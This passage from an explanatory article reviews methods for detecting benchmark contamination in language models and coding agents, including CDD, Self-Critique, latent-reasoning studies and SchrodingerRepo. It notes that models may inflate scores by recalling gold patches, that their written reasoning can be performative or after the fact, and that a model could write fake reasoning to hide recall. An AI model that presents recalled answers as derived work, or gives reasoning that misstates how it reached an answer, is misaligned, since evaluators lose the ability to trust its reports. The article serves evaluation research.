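For CodeGen-Multi, an older model, the values for Java correspond to a perplexity of 1.16 on the benchmark and 2.34 on new code. Ramos and colleagues also gave the models the start of a passage and checked whether they produced the next five tokens exactly. CodeGen-Multi did so 82% of the time on Defects4J and 48% on new Java code. For one bug, it reproduced the next twelve lines of the corrected file, including a programmer's comment, "assume 3 matches". The task does not require that wording, so the comment is much better evidence of recall than the code around it.

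Across the models, five-token accuracy on the new code averaged 47% for Java and 48% for Python, which the researchers attribute to common coding patterns. An accuracy of 50% on a benchmark would therefore be unremarkable.

Ramos and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in this comparison. The new projects may differ from the famous ones in the benchmarks, so they might be harder to predict for reasons other than exposure. Also, a fix usually changes only a few lines, so a model that had seen only the faulty file would still predict the corrected one well. The low scores are therefore stronger evidence of familiarity with the project than with the fix.

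Ramos and colleagues concluded that newer models trained on more data, such as Llama 3.1, showed less memorization. But their regression also found that larger models and models with more training data predicted code slightly better in general, which complicates using perplexity to measure memorization. The study is also dated, since it tested models with training cutoffs only up to 2024. It tested them before any further training as assistants, and scored files instead of agents' attempted fixes. In OpenAI's 2026 tests, every frontier model reproduced some gold patches or task descriptions, which showed that newer and larger models still recalled specific benchmark material.

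### Whether familiarity predicts an agent's score

Familiarity with a solution may not help a model much when it works as an agent. *MLE-bench* (2024) looked for this benefit on 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best prediction model for a dataset. Winners often publish their methods in the site's forums. An agent gets the data and the rules, and has 24 hours to train its own model and submit predictions.

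The researchers measured familiarity as the average probability that GPT-4o's base model, the version before it became an assistant, gave to each token in a competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts. They found no correlation between familiarity and the scores of an agent running GPT-4o. They also rewrote all 75 competition descriptions to hide which competitions they were. The agent won medals in 8.4% of attempts with the rewritten descriptions, compared with 8.5% with the originals.

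This is reasonable evidence that recognizing a competition did not greatly inflate GPT-4o's score, but weaker evidence that familiarity had no effect. Average probability partly reflects how ordinary the writing is, and the most discussed competitions may also be the hardest, which could cancel out any benefit from familiarity. GPT-4o rarely won medals in any of the competitions, and an agent that knows a winner's strategy still has to program and train it. A stronger agent might be able to use the same knowledge. *MLE-bench* warns that its findings may not hold for later models.

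Later work has not settled this for stronger agents. *AgentGA* (2026) tests agents on another set of public Kaggle competitions and treats its scores as performance that may draw on the underlying models' prior knowledge, not as solving each task from scratch. It compares agents running the same model so that both have the same potential exposure to the tasks. One agent may still make better use of what the model has memorized, and the paper says the size of this effect is unmeasured.

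### When repeated attempts give the same answer

Most users of closed models see only the text, not the probabilities. For this situation, Dong and colleagues developed CDD, short for Contamination Detection via output Distribution. It relies on the idea that a model which has memorized an answer will keep giving it, even with randomness in its choice of words. The test has four steps:

1. Generate one answer at temperature 0, so that the model always picks the most likely token.
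2. Generate 50 more answers to the same prompt at temperature 0.8.
3. Count how many tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn each of the 50 answers into the first.
4. Calculate the "peakedness", the share of the 50 answers within a small distance of the first, and flag the task if it exceeds a threshold.

By default, an answer is close if the number of changes is at most 5% of the length of the longest answer, with that length capped at 100 tokens. The threshold for a flag is a peakedness of 0.01, so a single close match among 50 answers is enough, since it gives a peakedness of 0.02.

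Dong and colleagues justify the method with a calculation. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.95, a second sample will match all of them only about 0.6% of the time. But the same calculation shows that the test is unsuitable for short fixes. With ten tokens, the chance of an exact match is 60%, so about 30 of the 50 answers would match without any memorization. Even with 100 tokens, the chance that at least one of 50 answers matches exactly is about 26%. One exact match is enough to trigger the default threshold, and near matches also count.

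CDD performed well in its original tests. The researchers trained four models of about 7 billion parameters on the test questions of HumanEval or of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then mixed answers from these models with answers from versions that had not trained on the questions. CDD identified exposure correctly in 71.5% of the coding cases, compared with 51.3% for perplexity computed on the reference answer. Both groups of answers were to the same questions, which is a useful control. But the models were weak. The unexposed model solved 21.9% of the tasks in the one set-up for which the paper breaks down the scores. A current model that assigns high probability to the right answer would produce much less varied outputs.

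Their test of ChatGPT shows how this can mislead. With a stricter threshold, CDD flagged 41.5% of HumanEval tasks for the November 2023 version and none of 90 programming problems published after the model's training data ended. ChatGPT solved 72.5% of the HumanEval tasks but only 7.9% of the new problems. Its outputs may have been more peaked on HumanEval because it had seen those tasks in training, or because they were much easier for it.

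Dong and colleagues also propose a corrected score, TED, which discards duplicates and answers too similar to the most likely one before calculating pass@1. This reduced pass@1 from 93.0% to 30.8% for a model that had trained on the test questions 20 times, but only from 21.9% to 20.9% for the unexposed model. However, on a task with one natural solution, TED would discard correct answers that a capable model had derived each time. Later tests of coding agents similarly compare patches from repeated sessions with the gold patch.

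### CDD can also miss exposure

A model can learn from leaked answers without always producing the same output. Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, tested this on small open Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. Sela randomly assigned some questions from GSM8K, HumanEval and MATH to the training data, in 1, 5 or 10 copies, and held others back. The models were trained for 3 passes over the data, or 20 in some runs. Some runs updated all the model's parameters, while others trained only a small or a larger add-on module.

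The table gives the accuracy of CDD and of perplexity on HumanEval for the largest model after three passes. Guessing gives 0.50.

| What training changed | 1 copy: CDD / perplexity | 5 copies: CDD / perplexity | 10 copies: CDD / perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small add-on module | 0.53 / 0.53 | 0.50 / 0.56 | 0.50 / 0.67 |
| Larger add-on module | 0.50 / 0.59 | 0.53 / 0.97 | 0.84 / 1.00 |
| All parameters | 0.52 / 0.64 | 0.58 / 1.00 | 0.72 / 1.00 |

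With one copy, CDD's accuracy was between 0.50 and 0.53 on all three benchmarks. Perplexity was often more accurate and reached 1.00 on GSM8K when training changed all parameters. Across the 27 combinations of benchmark, training method and number of copies, accuracy exceeded 0.55 in 7 for CDD and in 26 for perplexity.

One GSM8K question asks how many crayons a girl has after losing half of her 18 and buying 20 more. A model with the small module had trained on ten copies of the question and its answer, 29. At temperature 0 it answered 42, and a random sample gave 38. The model with all parameters trained reproduced the correct solution word for word both times. CDD can detect exposure only when it leads to this kind of repetition. A low CDD score is therefore poor evidence that a model has not trained on a benchmark, at least for models this small. Sela warns against extending the result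 to larger models, and suggests that CDD worked in the original study because even a small module on a 7-billion-parameter model has millions of parameters to adjust.

The good results for perplexity need similar caution. Sela computed it on the questions, not the solutions, so it measured whether the models recognized the prompts. Dong and colleagues had computed it on the answers, with far worse results. Sela also chose each method's threshold using the same questions that measured its accuracy, which favors all the methods. The seen and unseen questions were random draws from the same benchmarks, so they were about equally difficult on average. This makes the experiment a fair test of exposure, but it doesn't test the hard case for an evaluator, which is distinguishing an unseen task with an easy answer from a memorized one.

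### Reasoning models leave weaker traces

The leading models now get further training to reason in writing before they answer. Two studies from October 2025 found that this training makes exposure much harder to detect.

In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, on half of the questions from six mathematics and science benchmarks, with worked answers from a stronger model. They kept the other half unseen. They then trained the model on other problems using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and training raises the probability of those that earn more than the group's average reward. They applied ten contamination detectors to the model's own answers before and after the reinforcement learning.

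Before reinforcement learning, perplexity-type scores detected exposure with an AUC of 0.755, and Min-k% Prob with 0.750. Afterward, both AUCs were 0.613. A method that used a reference model trained on similar data did better, but its AUC also fell, from 0.891 to 0.801. CDD stayed at about 0.55 throughout. As training continued to 156 steps, perplexity and Min-k% Prob fell close to chance.

The model kept more than half of its advantage from the leak after reinforcement learning on other problems. It initially averaged 47.2% when trained with the leaked questions and 38.4% when trained without them. After the reinforcement learning, the exposed model scored 45.6%. Wang and colleagues compare this with the original 38.4% and put the remaining inflation at 7.1 percentage points. A clean model that went through the same reinforcement learning scored 40.5%, which is a fairer baseline. By that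 measure, the advantage shrank from 8.8 to 5.1 points, while most of the evidence of the leak disappeared.

They trace the effect to clipping, a common safeguard that ignores updates that would change the model too much at once. According to their analysis, clipping mostly removes unusual correct answers, which are more common for unseen questions. The model then learns mainly from typical correct answers. Because it was less sure of these on unseen questions, their probability can rise more there, which narrows the gap between seen and unseen questions. When Wang and colleagues turned clipping off, the AUC of the perplexity-type score fell by 2 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 14 with clipping on.

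In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues trained models that could already reason on benchmark questions with full written reasoning, as the last step of training. One model's average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%. The detector Min-k% Prob reached an AUC of only 0.62 for that model and between 0.55 and 0.60 for the other three. The models' confidence had risen about equally on seen and unseen questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned a way of reasoning that carries over to similar questions, rather than memorized particular answers. If so, part of the gain is skill at this kind of question, and the detectors were correct not to flag that part as recall.

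Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, studied leaks in the reinforcement learning stage. Ordinary training teaches a model to predict a given text, which directly lowers that text's perplexity. Reinforcement learning rewards a correct final answer however the model reaches it, so the reference solution need not become more predictable. They propose checking instead whether the model keeps solving a question the same way, because this may happen after it has earned rewards on that question.

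Their test, Self-Critique, first has the model answer the question at temperature 0. A second prompt includes that answer and asks for a different solution. For each token in both answers, the test calculates the entropy

H = −Σ p(v) · log p(v)

over the possible next tokens v. Entropy is near 0 when the model is almost certain and 0.69 when it is torn between two equally likely tokens. The test then compares the two sequences of entropies, with a penalty if the answers differ in length. If they are very similar, the model has probably stuck to the same path despite the instruction, and the question counts as exposed.

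To evaluate the test, Tao and colleagues put half of the problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, into the reinforcement learning data. They did the same with two kinds of artificial logic puzzle, which the models could not have seen before. Self-Critique had an average AUC of 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.64 for DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct. Perplexity scored 0.51 and 0.53, and CDD scored 0.51 and 0.50. Self-Critique worked almost as well with only the three most likely tokens at each step, so evaluators could use it when they have access to only a few token probabilities.

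An AUC of 0.70 still means that the test ranks the wrong question higher in three out of ten pairs. The AIME results also rest on few problems, since each year's competition has only 30. And the test could mistake an easy task for a memorized one, just as CDD can. If a bug has only one sensible one-line fix, a model that has just worked it out may have no other answer to give. The username bug does allow a second answer, because Grosse's pattern would have worked as well as the one the developers chose.

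## Immediate answers without written reasoning

A model that remembers a fix can write it down without analyzing the bug first, so an answer that opens with the patch may indicate memorization. *Cross-Context Verification*, by Tae-Eun Song, makes the strongest claim for this sign. On nine tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the solutions without written reasoning were exactly the ones Song considers recalled.

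### The test on nine tasks

Song gave Claude Opus 4.6 each task in five separate sessions at temperature 0. Each session was a new conversation containing only the text of the issue, so the model had to write patches for files it could not open. Song compared the five patches with each other and with the gold patch, and combined the results in a contamination score:

score = 0.5 · g + 0.3 · (1 − d) + 0.2 · (1 − σ)

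Here g is the average line overlap between the model's five patches and the gold patch, from 0 to 1, and σ is the standard deviation of those five overlaps. The diversity d is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of patches. A task counts as contaminated if it scores at least 0.6.

Under a separate rule, an output has "no reasoning" if it opens with the patch and is under 300 tokens long, and "full reasoning" if it opens with a phrase such as "Let me analyze". Song also ran the benchmark's tests on patches from a second set of runs.

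The table lists the tasks by score. A task is "suspected" if a frontier model had reportedly reproduced the fix or comments from it. Lengths and times are averages over five sessions.

| Task | Original group | Score | Tokens | Seconds | Opens with reasoning | Runs passing the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| django-11451 | Suspected | 1.000 | 154 | 4.5 | No | 5 of 5 |
| django-11099 | Suspected | 0.956 | 256 | 5.5 | No | 5 of 5 |
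| astropy-7606 | Faulty tests | 0.641 | 473 | 7.3 | No | 0 of 5 |
| pytest-7571 | Control | 0.529 | 1,084 | 17.0 | Yes | 0 of 5 |
| astropy-13236 | Suspected | 0.509 | 1,156 | 16.8 | Yes | 0 of 5 |
| xarray-3151 | Control | 0.457 | 1,424 | 21.4 | Yes | 0 of 5 |
| django-10097 | Faulty tests | 0.429 | 1,320 | 19.9 | Yes | 0 of 5 |
| sklearn-14894 | Control | 0.406 | 1,164 | 16.5 | Yes | 0 of 5 |
| matplotlib-20488 | Faulty tests | 0.368 | 1,246 | 19.1 | Yes | 0 of 5 |

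The five patches for the username bug (django-11099) were byte-for-byte identical, as were the five for the login bug (django-11451). The three tasks that Song classes as contaminated took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 18.5 seconds for the other six. All 15 outputs for those three tasks opened with the patch, while all 30 outputs for the other six opened with analysis.

The strongest evidence of memory is that the two Django patches applied to the code and passed every test, although according to Song the model never saw the repository. A patch normally has to quote some of the lines around the change, so the model must have reproduced those lines from memory. However, the old files are in every earlier copy of Django, and a model could have memorized them without memorizing the fix. The patches for astropy-13236 also applied in all five runs but failed the tests, and Song counts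 that task as genuine reasoning.

### Why the comparison is weak

The response times, which Song presents as independent support, mostly reflect the length of the output. A formula of 2.5 seconds plus one second for every 75 tokens predicts all nine average times to within about 1.5 seconds. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token whether it is recalling an answer or deriving one, so shorter answers take less time either way.

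The immediate answers were also to easier tasks. Song picked the two Django bugs because models had reproduced their fixes, and picked control tasks that fewer than half of the systems on public leaderboards had solved. Claude Opus 4.6 then failed the tests in all 30 runs on the six tasks in the "genuine reasoning" group. The study therefore compares fixes that the model may have recalled with failed attempts to work one out. It includes no correct fix that the model worked out, so it can't show whether the model would write a long analysis before giving one. The model also wasn't given the code, so it was unlikely to work out a fix for any bug that depends on details outside the issue text.

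Like CDD, the score rises when a model's answers are consistent, so a model that derives the only sensible fix every time counts as contaminated. If all five patches are identical, d and σ are both zero and the score is at least 0.5. An overlap of 0.2 with the gold patch then raises it to 0.6. Five of the six tasks in the "genuine reasoning" group had more overlap than that, so they would have counted as contaminated if the model had repeated one of its typical answers.

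Short outputs are also more likely than long ones to match by chance. Even at temperature 0, small differences in how the hardware carries out the calculations can make two runs diverge. If the chance of divergence were 1 in 1,000 at each token, 86% of pairs would match in full at 154 tokens, but only 30% at 1,200 tokens.

The third "contaminated" case, astropy-7606, depends on the method's own signals. Song first grouped it with the faulty tests, then reclassified it because its patches were almost identical and came without analysis. The patches overlapped little with the gold patch and failed the tests. Song suggests that the model had memorized a different solution, possibly from an online discussion, but does not identify one. The outputs averaged 473 tokens, above the 300-token limit in the rule for "no reasoning".

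Song also moved astropy-13236 out of the suspected group. The final groups are the tasks that scored above and below 0.6, so the scores must separate them perfectly. The reported p-value of 0.012 is 1/84, the chance of picking the three highest scores out of nine at random. With Song's original groups, the suspected tasks score higher in 16 of 18 pairs and the p-value is 0.048, which is still some evidence that the score tracks earlier suspicions.

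The rule about written reasoning doesn't use the score, but it has only six tasks on the "genuine" side. Runs on the same task tend to have the same result, so the 30 outputs are closer to six independent observations than to 30. The model wrote analysis on all six tasks, but this is compatible, at the 95% level, with it skipping analysis on up to 39% of the tasks it does not recall. If the rate were 39%, an immediate answer would multiply the odds of memorization by about 2.5 at most, which would raise a 20% prior to 39%.

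Song's study lacks a control set of short, easy bugs that appeared after the model's training data ended. If Claude Opus 4.6 also answered these at once, with the same patch each time, that behavior would be a sign that a bug is easy. If it analyzed them first, Song's interpretation would be much stronger. Song acknowledges that the rule needs testing on other problems and mentions an extension to 30 tasks.

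### Solving new problems without writing steps

Other experiments show that models can answer new questions correctly without writing any steps. Researchers call written steps "chain of thought" and steps that happen only in the model's internal calculations "latent reasoning".

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested this with questions that chain several facts together, such as "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" The model must retrieve the age, 86, then the element, radon, and write only the answer. Greenblatt chose combinations of facts that were unlikely to occur together in the training data, and ensured that always guessing the most common answer would be correct less than 5% of the time.

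Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7% right, and the much older GPT-4 got 9.7% and 3.9%. No model did much better than chance on the four-step questions. The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt prompted it to start with the answer and marked a response wrong if it came with any reasoning, but the model could still have done some hidden reasoning.

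The best results came when the prompt included "filler" after the question, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300. The numbers contain no information about the problem, but they give the model more tokens over which to compute. Without filler, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell to 46% on two-step questions and 18% on three-step questions.

The individual facts in these questions still come from memory. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) avoids this by using small systems of equations, in which models must compute every intermediate value from the numbers in the prompt. An example would be finding 3y − 79, given that x = 51 and y = 2x − 21. With no written steps, the open model DeepSeek V3 solved 31% of the problems, and with filler it solved 61%. Kimi K2, another open model, went from 18% to 36%.

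To check whether the filler was involved in the calculation, Brauer and colleagues read the model's internal state at the filler positions and found the intermediate values there. They then copied this state from one problem into another with the same arithmetic but a different value of y. This changed the model's answer in 35% of cases, and in 6% the model gave the other problem's answer. Most of the changes only made the answer wrong, so the copied state mattered but was only part of the computation.

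When a model writes a patch, it usually starts with file names and unchanged lines, so it has processed many tokens before it reaches the decisive change. It might use these tokens the way it uses filler, although Brauer and colleagues tested only dots, numbers and letters. The model might also combine unfamiliar details in a new bug report with what it already knows about a famous project's code. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers trained models on invented facts, which rules out memorized answers. The models could not combine two invented facts without writing out their reasoning, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

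A model processes each token through a fixed number of layers, and *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, reports that this depth strictly limits how many reasoning steps the model can take without writing. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models of different sizes and asked them for a person's birth year, which they had to infer through an intermediate person. Only the largest models, with 8 billion parameters, reached about 50% accuracy, and most of the others stayed close to guessing. Adding 500 tokens of background text to the prompt removed most of the large models' advantage. These models are much smaller than Gemini 3 Pro, but the effect of background text suggests that latent reasoning may be harder for an agent whose prompt already contains thousands of tokens of code.

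When a model succeeds immediately, p in the Bayes calculation should be the chance that a model without the memorized solution answers correctly without writing steps. If Gemini 3 Pro's results are a fair guide, an immediate correct answer to a two-step question can multiply the odds of memorization by at most 1/0.60, or about 1.7. The limit is 2.9 for three steps and could be 20 or more for four. An immediate fix is therefore weak evidence of memorization when the bug report almost states the solution, as in the username bug, but much stronger evidence when the fix depends on following a long chain of function calls.

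An example of this stronger evidence comes from mathematics. Greenblatt had earlier given Claude Opus 4.5 about 900 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from less well-known sources, and required an immediate answer. The model solved 45% of them, or 51% with filler, and did worse on the harder ones. On several famous collections, including past AIME papers, it solved 80% to 90% without written steps, and its success was unrelated to difficulty. Greenblatt took this pattern, which single answers could not have revealed, as a sign of contamination, because without memorization harder problems should be harder to answer immediately.

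### Reasoning written after the answer is settled

Written reasoning does not prove that a model derived its answer, because a model may recall an answer and still write several paragraphs before giving it.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, measured how early two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, settle on an answer. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mainly test factual knowledge, and from GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science problems. At each point in the written reasoning, they tried to predict the model's final choice in three ways:

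- A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, estimated the answer.
- The researchers cut the reasoning off and made the model answer immediately.
- Another language model read the text so far and judged whether it pointed to an answer.

On MMLU-Redux, the first two methods could often predict the answer near the start of the reasoning, well before the reader could find it in the text. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. They measure it as the difference between how quickly the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rise as the reasoning continues, so a value near 0 means the two rise together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS 120B, it was 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so that model wrote some performative reasoning even on the harder questions.

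Stopping the model once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Larger models in the DeepSeek-R1 family settled on an answer earlier than smaller ones on MMLU questions. The length of the written reasoning is therefore a poor guide to how much of it the model needed, especially for strong models on easy questions. Backtracking and sudden realizations in the text were more informative, because they occurred almost only in responses where the probe showed a large shift in the model's internal answer.

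Other studies using different methods also found that models commit to an answer early. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of each answer after every reasoning step. These probabilities typically jumped to stable values in one step, well before the reasoning ended. Cutting the reasoning off at that point shortened it by up to 55% with little effect on performance. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), probes could predict the final answer before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers altered the model's internal activations to push it toward a different answer, it sometimes invented facts to support the new one.

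In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for agents deciding whether to call a tool, for instance to run a search. A probe could predict the decision with high confidence, in some cases before the first token of reasoning. Changing the corresponding activations reversed the model's behavior in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The reasoning then often justified the reversed decision.

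None of these studies tested memorized bug fixes, and a model that settles on an answer early may have derived it quickly rather than recalled it. But the studies undermine one of Song's arguments. Song accepts that a model could learn to write fake reasoning to hide a recalled solution, but says that current models do not do this. A model can write analysis after settling on an answer without being trained to hide recall, because training for written reasoning already produces this on easy questions. GPT-5.2's success on the `edit_only` task also involved both recall and written reasoning.

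### How exam programs detect prior knowledge

Professional exams have a similar problem when questions leak. A candidate who has seen a question may answer it quickly and correctly, and so may a candidate who knows the subject well. Testing researchers call prior access to questions preknowledge, and look for it in computer records of response times.

The usual sign that a test-taker has seen a question beforehand is a correct answer given in an unexpectedly short time, and most of the work is in estimating the expected time. *Using Response Time to Detect Item Preknowledge in Computer-Based Licensure Examinations* compares later candidates' response times with those of candidates who sat the exam soon after its introduction. Toton and Maynes (2019), in *Detecting Examinees With Pre-knowledge in Experimental Data Using Conditional Scaling*, compare each response time with those of people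 who had no preknowledge, separately for right and wrong answers.

Chen, Lu and Moustaki (2019), in *Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data and Application to Cheating Detection*, adjust for both the person and the question. Their model has two parts:

log-odds of a correct answer = ability − difficulty + δ

log(response time) = time demand − speed − γ + random variation

Each person has an ability and a speed, and each question has a difficulty and a time demand. The terms δ and γ apply only if the person has preknowledge and the question has leaked. A quick answer is therefore suspicious only if it is faster than expected for that person on that question.

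Chen and colleagues applied the model to a licensing exam with 170 questions and 1,624 candidates. The organization running the exam had investigated and flagged 41 candidates as likely cheats and 64 questions as leaked. The model did not use these labels, so the researchers could check its results against them. They estimated γ at 0.62 and δ at 0.81, which means preknowledge cut the typical response time on a leaked question by 46% and multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.2.

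The table shows how well four measures distinguished the flagged candidates from the others.

| Measure | AUC |
|---|---|
| Total score | 0.552 |
| Average response time, unadjusted | 0.717 |
| Model using only the answers | 0.868 |
| Model using answers and response times | 0.892 |

Unadjusted speed did much worse than the full model. More able candidates tended to be faster, with a correlation of 0.41 between ability and speed, so judging by speed alone casts suspicion on good candidates. Most of the improvement came from the pattern of right and wrong answers, and response times added only a little.

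If each group's scores follow a bell curve and the threshold is halfway between the two averages, as assumed for Min-k% Prob, unadjusted speed would catch about 66% of the 41 likely cheats (about 27 people) and wrongly flag about 34% of the other candidates (about 540 people). Under the same assumptions, the full model's AUC corresponds to catching about 81% of the likely cheats and wrongly flagging about 19% of the others (about 300 people).

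Chen and colleagues avoid this by using a much stricter threshold, which keeps the expected share of innocent people among those flagged below a chosen limit. With a limit of 5%, the full model flagged 47 candidates. At the same limit in simulated exams, where the researchers knew who had preknowledge, a median of 4.8% of the flagged candidates were innocent. The simulated data followed the model's assumptions and had larger effects of preknowledge than the real exam showed. Chen and colleagues recommend using flags as a first screening, followed by further investigation.

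A single fast answer counts for very little in this model. Random variation in response time is large, with an estimated variance of 0.80 on the logarithmic scale. If a candidate's time on one leaked question is exactly typical of preknowledge, the likelihood ratio is

exp(γ² / (2 · variance)) = exp(0.62² / 1.60) ≈ 1.27

The model works because it combines many small differences. Twenty such times would multiply the odds by about 120 if the person's speed and the questions' time demands are known and the variations are independent.

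Other studies describe similar conditions. In the simulations for *Speed Difference Detection Based on Response Time Data*, detection was accurate only when candidates had seen at least 20% of the questions. Kasli, Zopluoglu and Toton (2023), in *A Deterministic Gated Lognormal Response Time Model to Identify Examinees*, found that their method depended heavily on knowing which questions had leaked. *The Effect of Item Preknowledge on Response Time* points out that all such methods assume that preknowledge changes response times.

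### Whether the exam method transfers to models

An evaluator could count the tokens a model writes before its fix instead of measuring response time, which also depends on the computers running the model. The evaluator would then adjust for how much the model usually writes, rather than for a person's usual speed. The amount a model writes is less stable than a person's speed. The same model may write 200 tokens or 5,000 depending on the prompt and on how much reasoning the user allows, so the evaluator would have to keep both fixed.

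The adjustment for the question is harder. In the licensing exam, only 41 of 1,624 candidates were under suspicion, so the other candidates' times could be used to estimate how long each question normally takes. But every current model may have seen the fix for a famous Django bug. If all the models answer a task quickly because they remember it, a statistical model fitted to their results will estimate that the task normally takes little time. Models that predate the fix are too weak to serve as a reference, just as they are for perplexity.

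An evaluator could address this problem by adapting the design with early and late candidates. The evaluator would run one model on many old tasks and on new tasks that match them in difficulty, length of fix and amount of help in the bug report. The new tasks would show how much the model usually writes before a correct fix of each kind. If it wrote much less on the old tasks and also solved more of them, memorization would be a plausible explanation. The licensing exam suggests that the difference in success may be more informative than the difference in how much the model writes.

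Such a comparison would be more informative about a whole benchmark than about one task. Claude Opus 4.6 used an average of 256 tokens on the username bug. To judge whether that is unusually few, an evaluator would need to know how many tokens the same model uses to fix a new one-line bug in a search pattern when given a report as helpful as Grosse's.

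## Agents that act without exploring

A coding agent that goes straight to the right file and changes the right line may have memorized the fix. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much agents depend on familiar code by disguising the codebases in SWE-bench Verified. The agents then solved fewer tasks and explored much more.

### What a trajectory records

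A trajectory is the full record of one run. It contains the agent's messages, its actions and what it observed after each action, such as a file's contents or a command's output. Chen and colleagues sort actions into six classes. The table gives an example of each class for the username bug.

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Navigate | List the folders in Django's code |
| Search | Search all files for `UsernameValidator` |
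| Read | Open the file that holds the two faulty checks |
| Probe | Run a few lines of Python to see whether a check accepts a name ending in a line break |
| Edit | Replace `$` with `\Z` |
| Test | Run Django's own tests for usernames |

The first four classes count as exploration, because they gather information.

Other researchers classify actions differently. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) has a separate class for reproducing the bug, which could count as probing or testing in the scheme above. Automatic labels also contain errors. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), Badertdinov and Golubev wrote rules to classify the actions in 143,209 trajectories and compared the results with labels from six language models on a sample of 500 actions. When at least five of the models agreed on the main type of action, the rules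 matched their label 82.4% of the time. A difference of a few percentage points between two agents could therefore come from the labeling.

### Why an agent may explore very little

An agent needs certain facts about the code to fix a bug, which it can read or remember. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, point out that only reading a fact leaves a trace in the trajectory. An agent that succeeds after reading almost nothing may therefore be relying on memory.

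But many tasks require little reading. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted the files that GPT-5 inspected on the SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved. GPT-5 inspected only one file on 53.8% of them and at most three on 88.0%. If a model also inspects only one file in half of the tasks it solves without memorization, then seeing it do so can at most double the odds that a success came from memorization. Even fixes that span several files may need little context. *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (2026) gave a model the locations to edit in 70 such tasks and had it answer in one step. Adding outlines of the surrounding code to the code to be edited did not help.

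Models also differ in how many actions they take. Badertdinov and Golubev compared Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 110 tasks from spring 2026, using the same agent program. Opus averaged 47.6 actions per run and Sol 12.8, although Opus ran at a higher effort setting. On one task, from the music library ytmusicapi, both models succeeded in all five runs. Opus averaged 25.4 actions to explore and Sol 4.6, partly because Opus searched in small steps, while Sol printed up to 800 lines of a file with one command. Sol's action count therefore understates how much code it read.

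The effort setting also affects how much a model explores. Raising it from the lowest to the highest level increased Claude Opus 4.8's average number of actions from 31.3 to 54.4, and more than half of the additional actions were exploration. Differences in exploration between models or settings may therefore reflect habit rather than memory.

Successful runs also tend to be shorter than failed ones. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) cites a study of three agent programs in which failed runs were 12% to 82% longer. The paper adds that an agent program can shorten runs by stopping early, searching efficiently or allowing only a few steps.

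Mohammadi and colleagues tested whether an agent's reading predicted its success on SWE-bench Verified. For each edit, they measured how many of the files directly linked to the edited file by imports the agent had recently read. In 122 trajectories, this measure predicted success no better than chance (AUC of about 0.49). The result fits the idea that agents rely on memory instead of reading when they work on famous projects, but Mohammadi and colleagues note that imports may be a poor guide to which files a particular bug requires.

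### How SchrodingerRepo disguises a codebase

A more direct test is to make familiar code look unfamiliar and see whether the same agent behaves differently. Chen and colleagues built a system called SchrodingerRepo for this purpose. It makes four levels of change, which researchers can apply separately or together:

1. **Rewording the issue.** One language model rewrites the bug report, and another checks that no requirement has been lost. A human engineer then reviews the result.
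2. **Renaming.** The system replaces the project's own names for files, folders, functions and classes.
3. **Reordering.** It shuffles the order of functions and classes within a file wherever the code still works in the new order.
4. **Rewriting.** A language model rewrites the code around the bug so that it looks different but behaves the same.

The renaming is reversible. The system splits each name into words and gives every word a plausible substitute. Django's `QuerySet`, a class that represents a set of database records, becomes `LedgerSuite`. "Query" can also become "Ledger" in other names, so related names still look related. Names from Python and outside libraries stay the same.

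The files on disk also keep their original names. A translator between the agent and the computer replaces the names in everything the agent sees, including the bug report, and restores the originals in the agent's commands. If the agent searches for `LedgerSuite`, the computer searches for `QuerySet`, and the agent sees the results with the substitute names.

Reordering and rewriting change the code itself, so they could accidentally fix the bug or break something else. Chen and colleagues therefore ran the benchmark's tests on every altered version and kept it only if the tests for the bug still failed and all previously passing tests still passed. Human reviewers also inspected 100 random tasks at each level to confirm that the original and disguised versions described the same problem and gave equivalent information. These checks are good evidence that the bug is still there, but not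 that it is equally easy to find.

To save computing time, Chen and colleagues reordered only the files that the gold patch changes and rewrote only the code related to it. The rest of the project kept its familiar order and style, so changing the whole project might have had a larger effect.

### What happened to scores and actions

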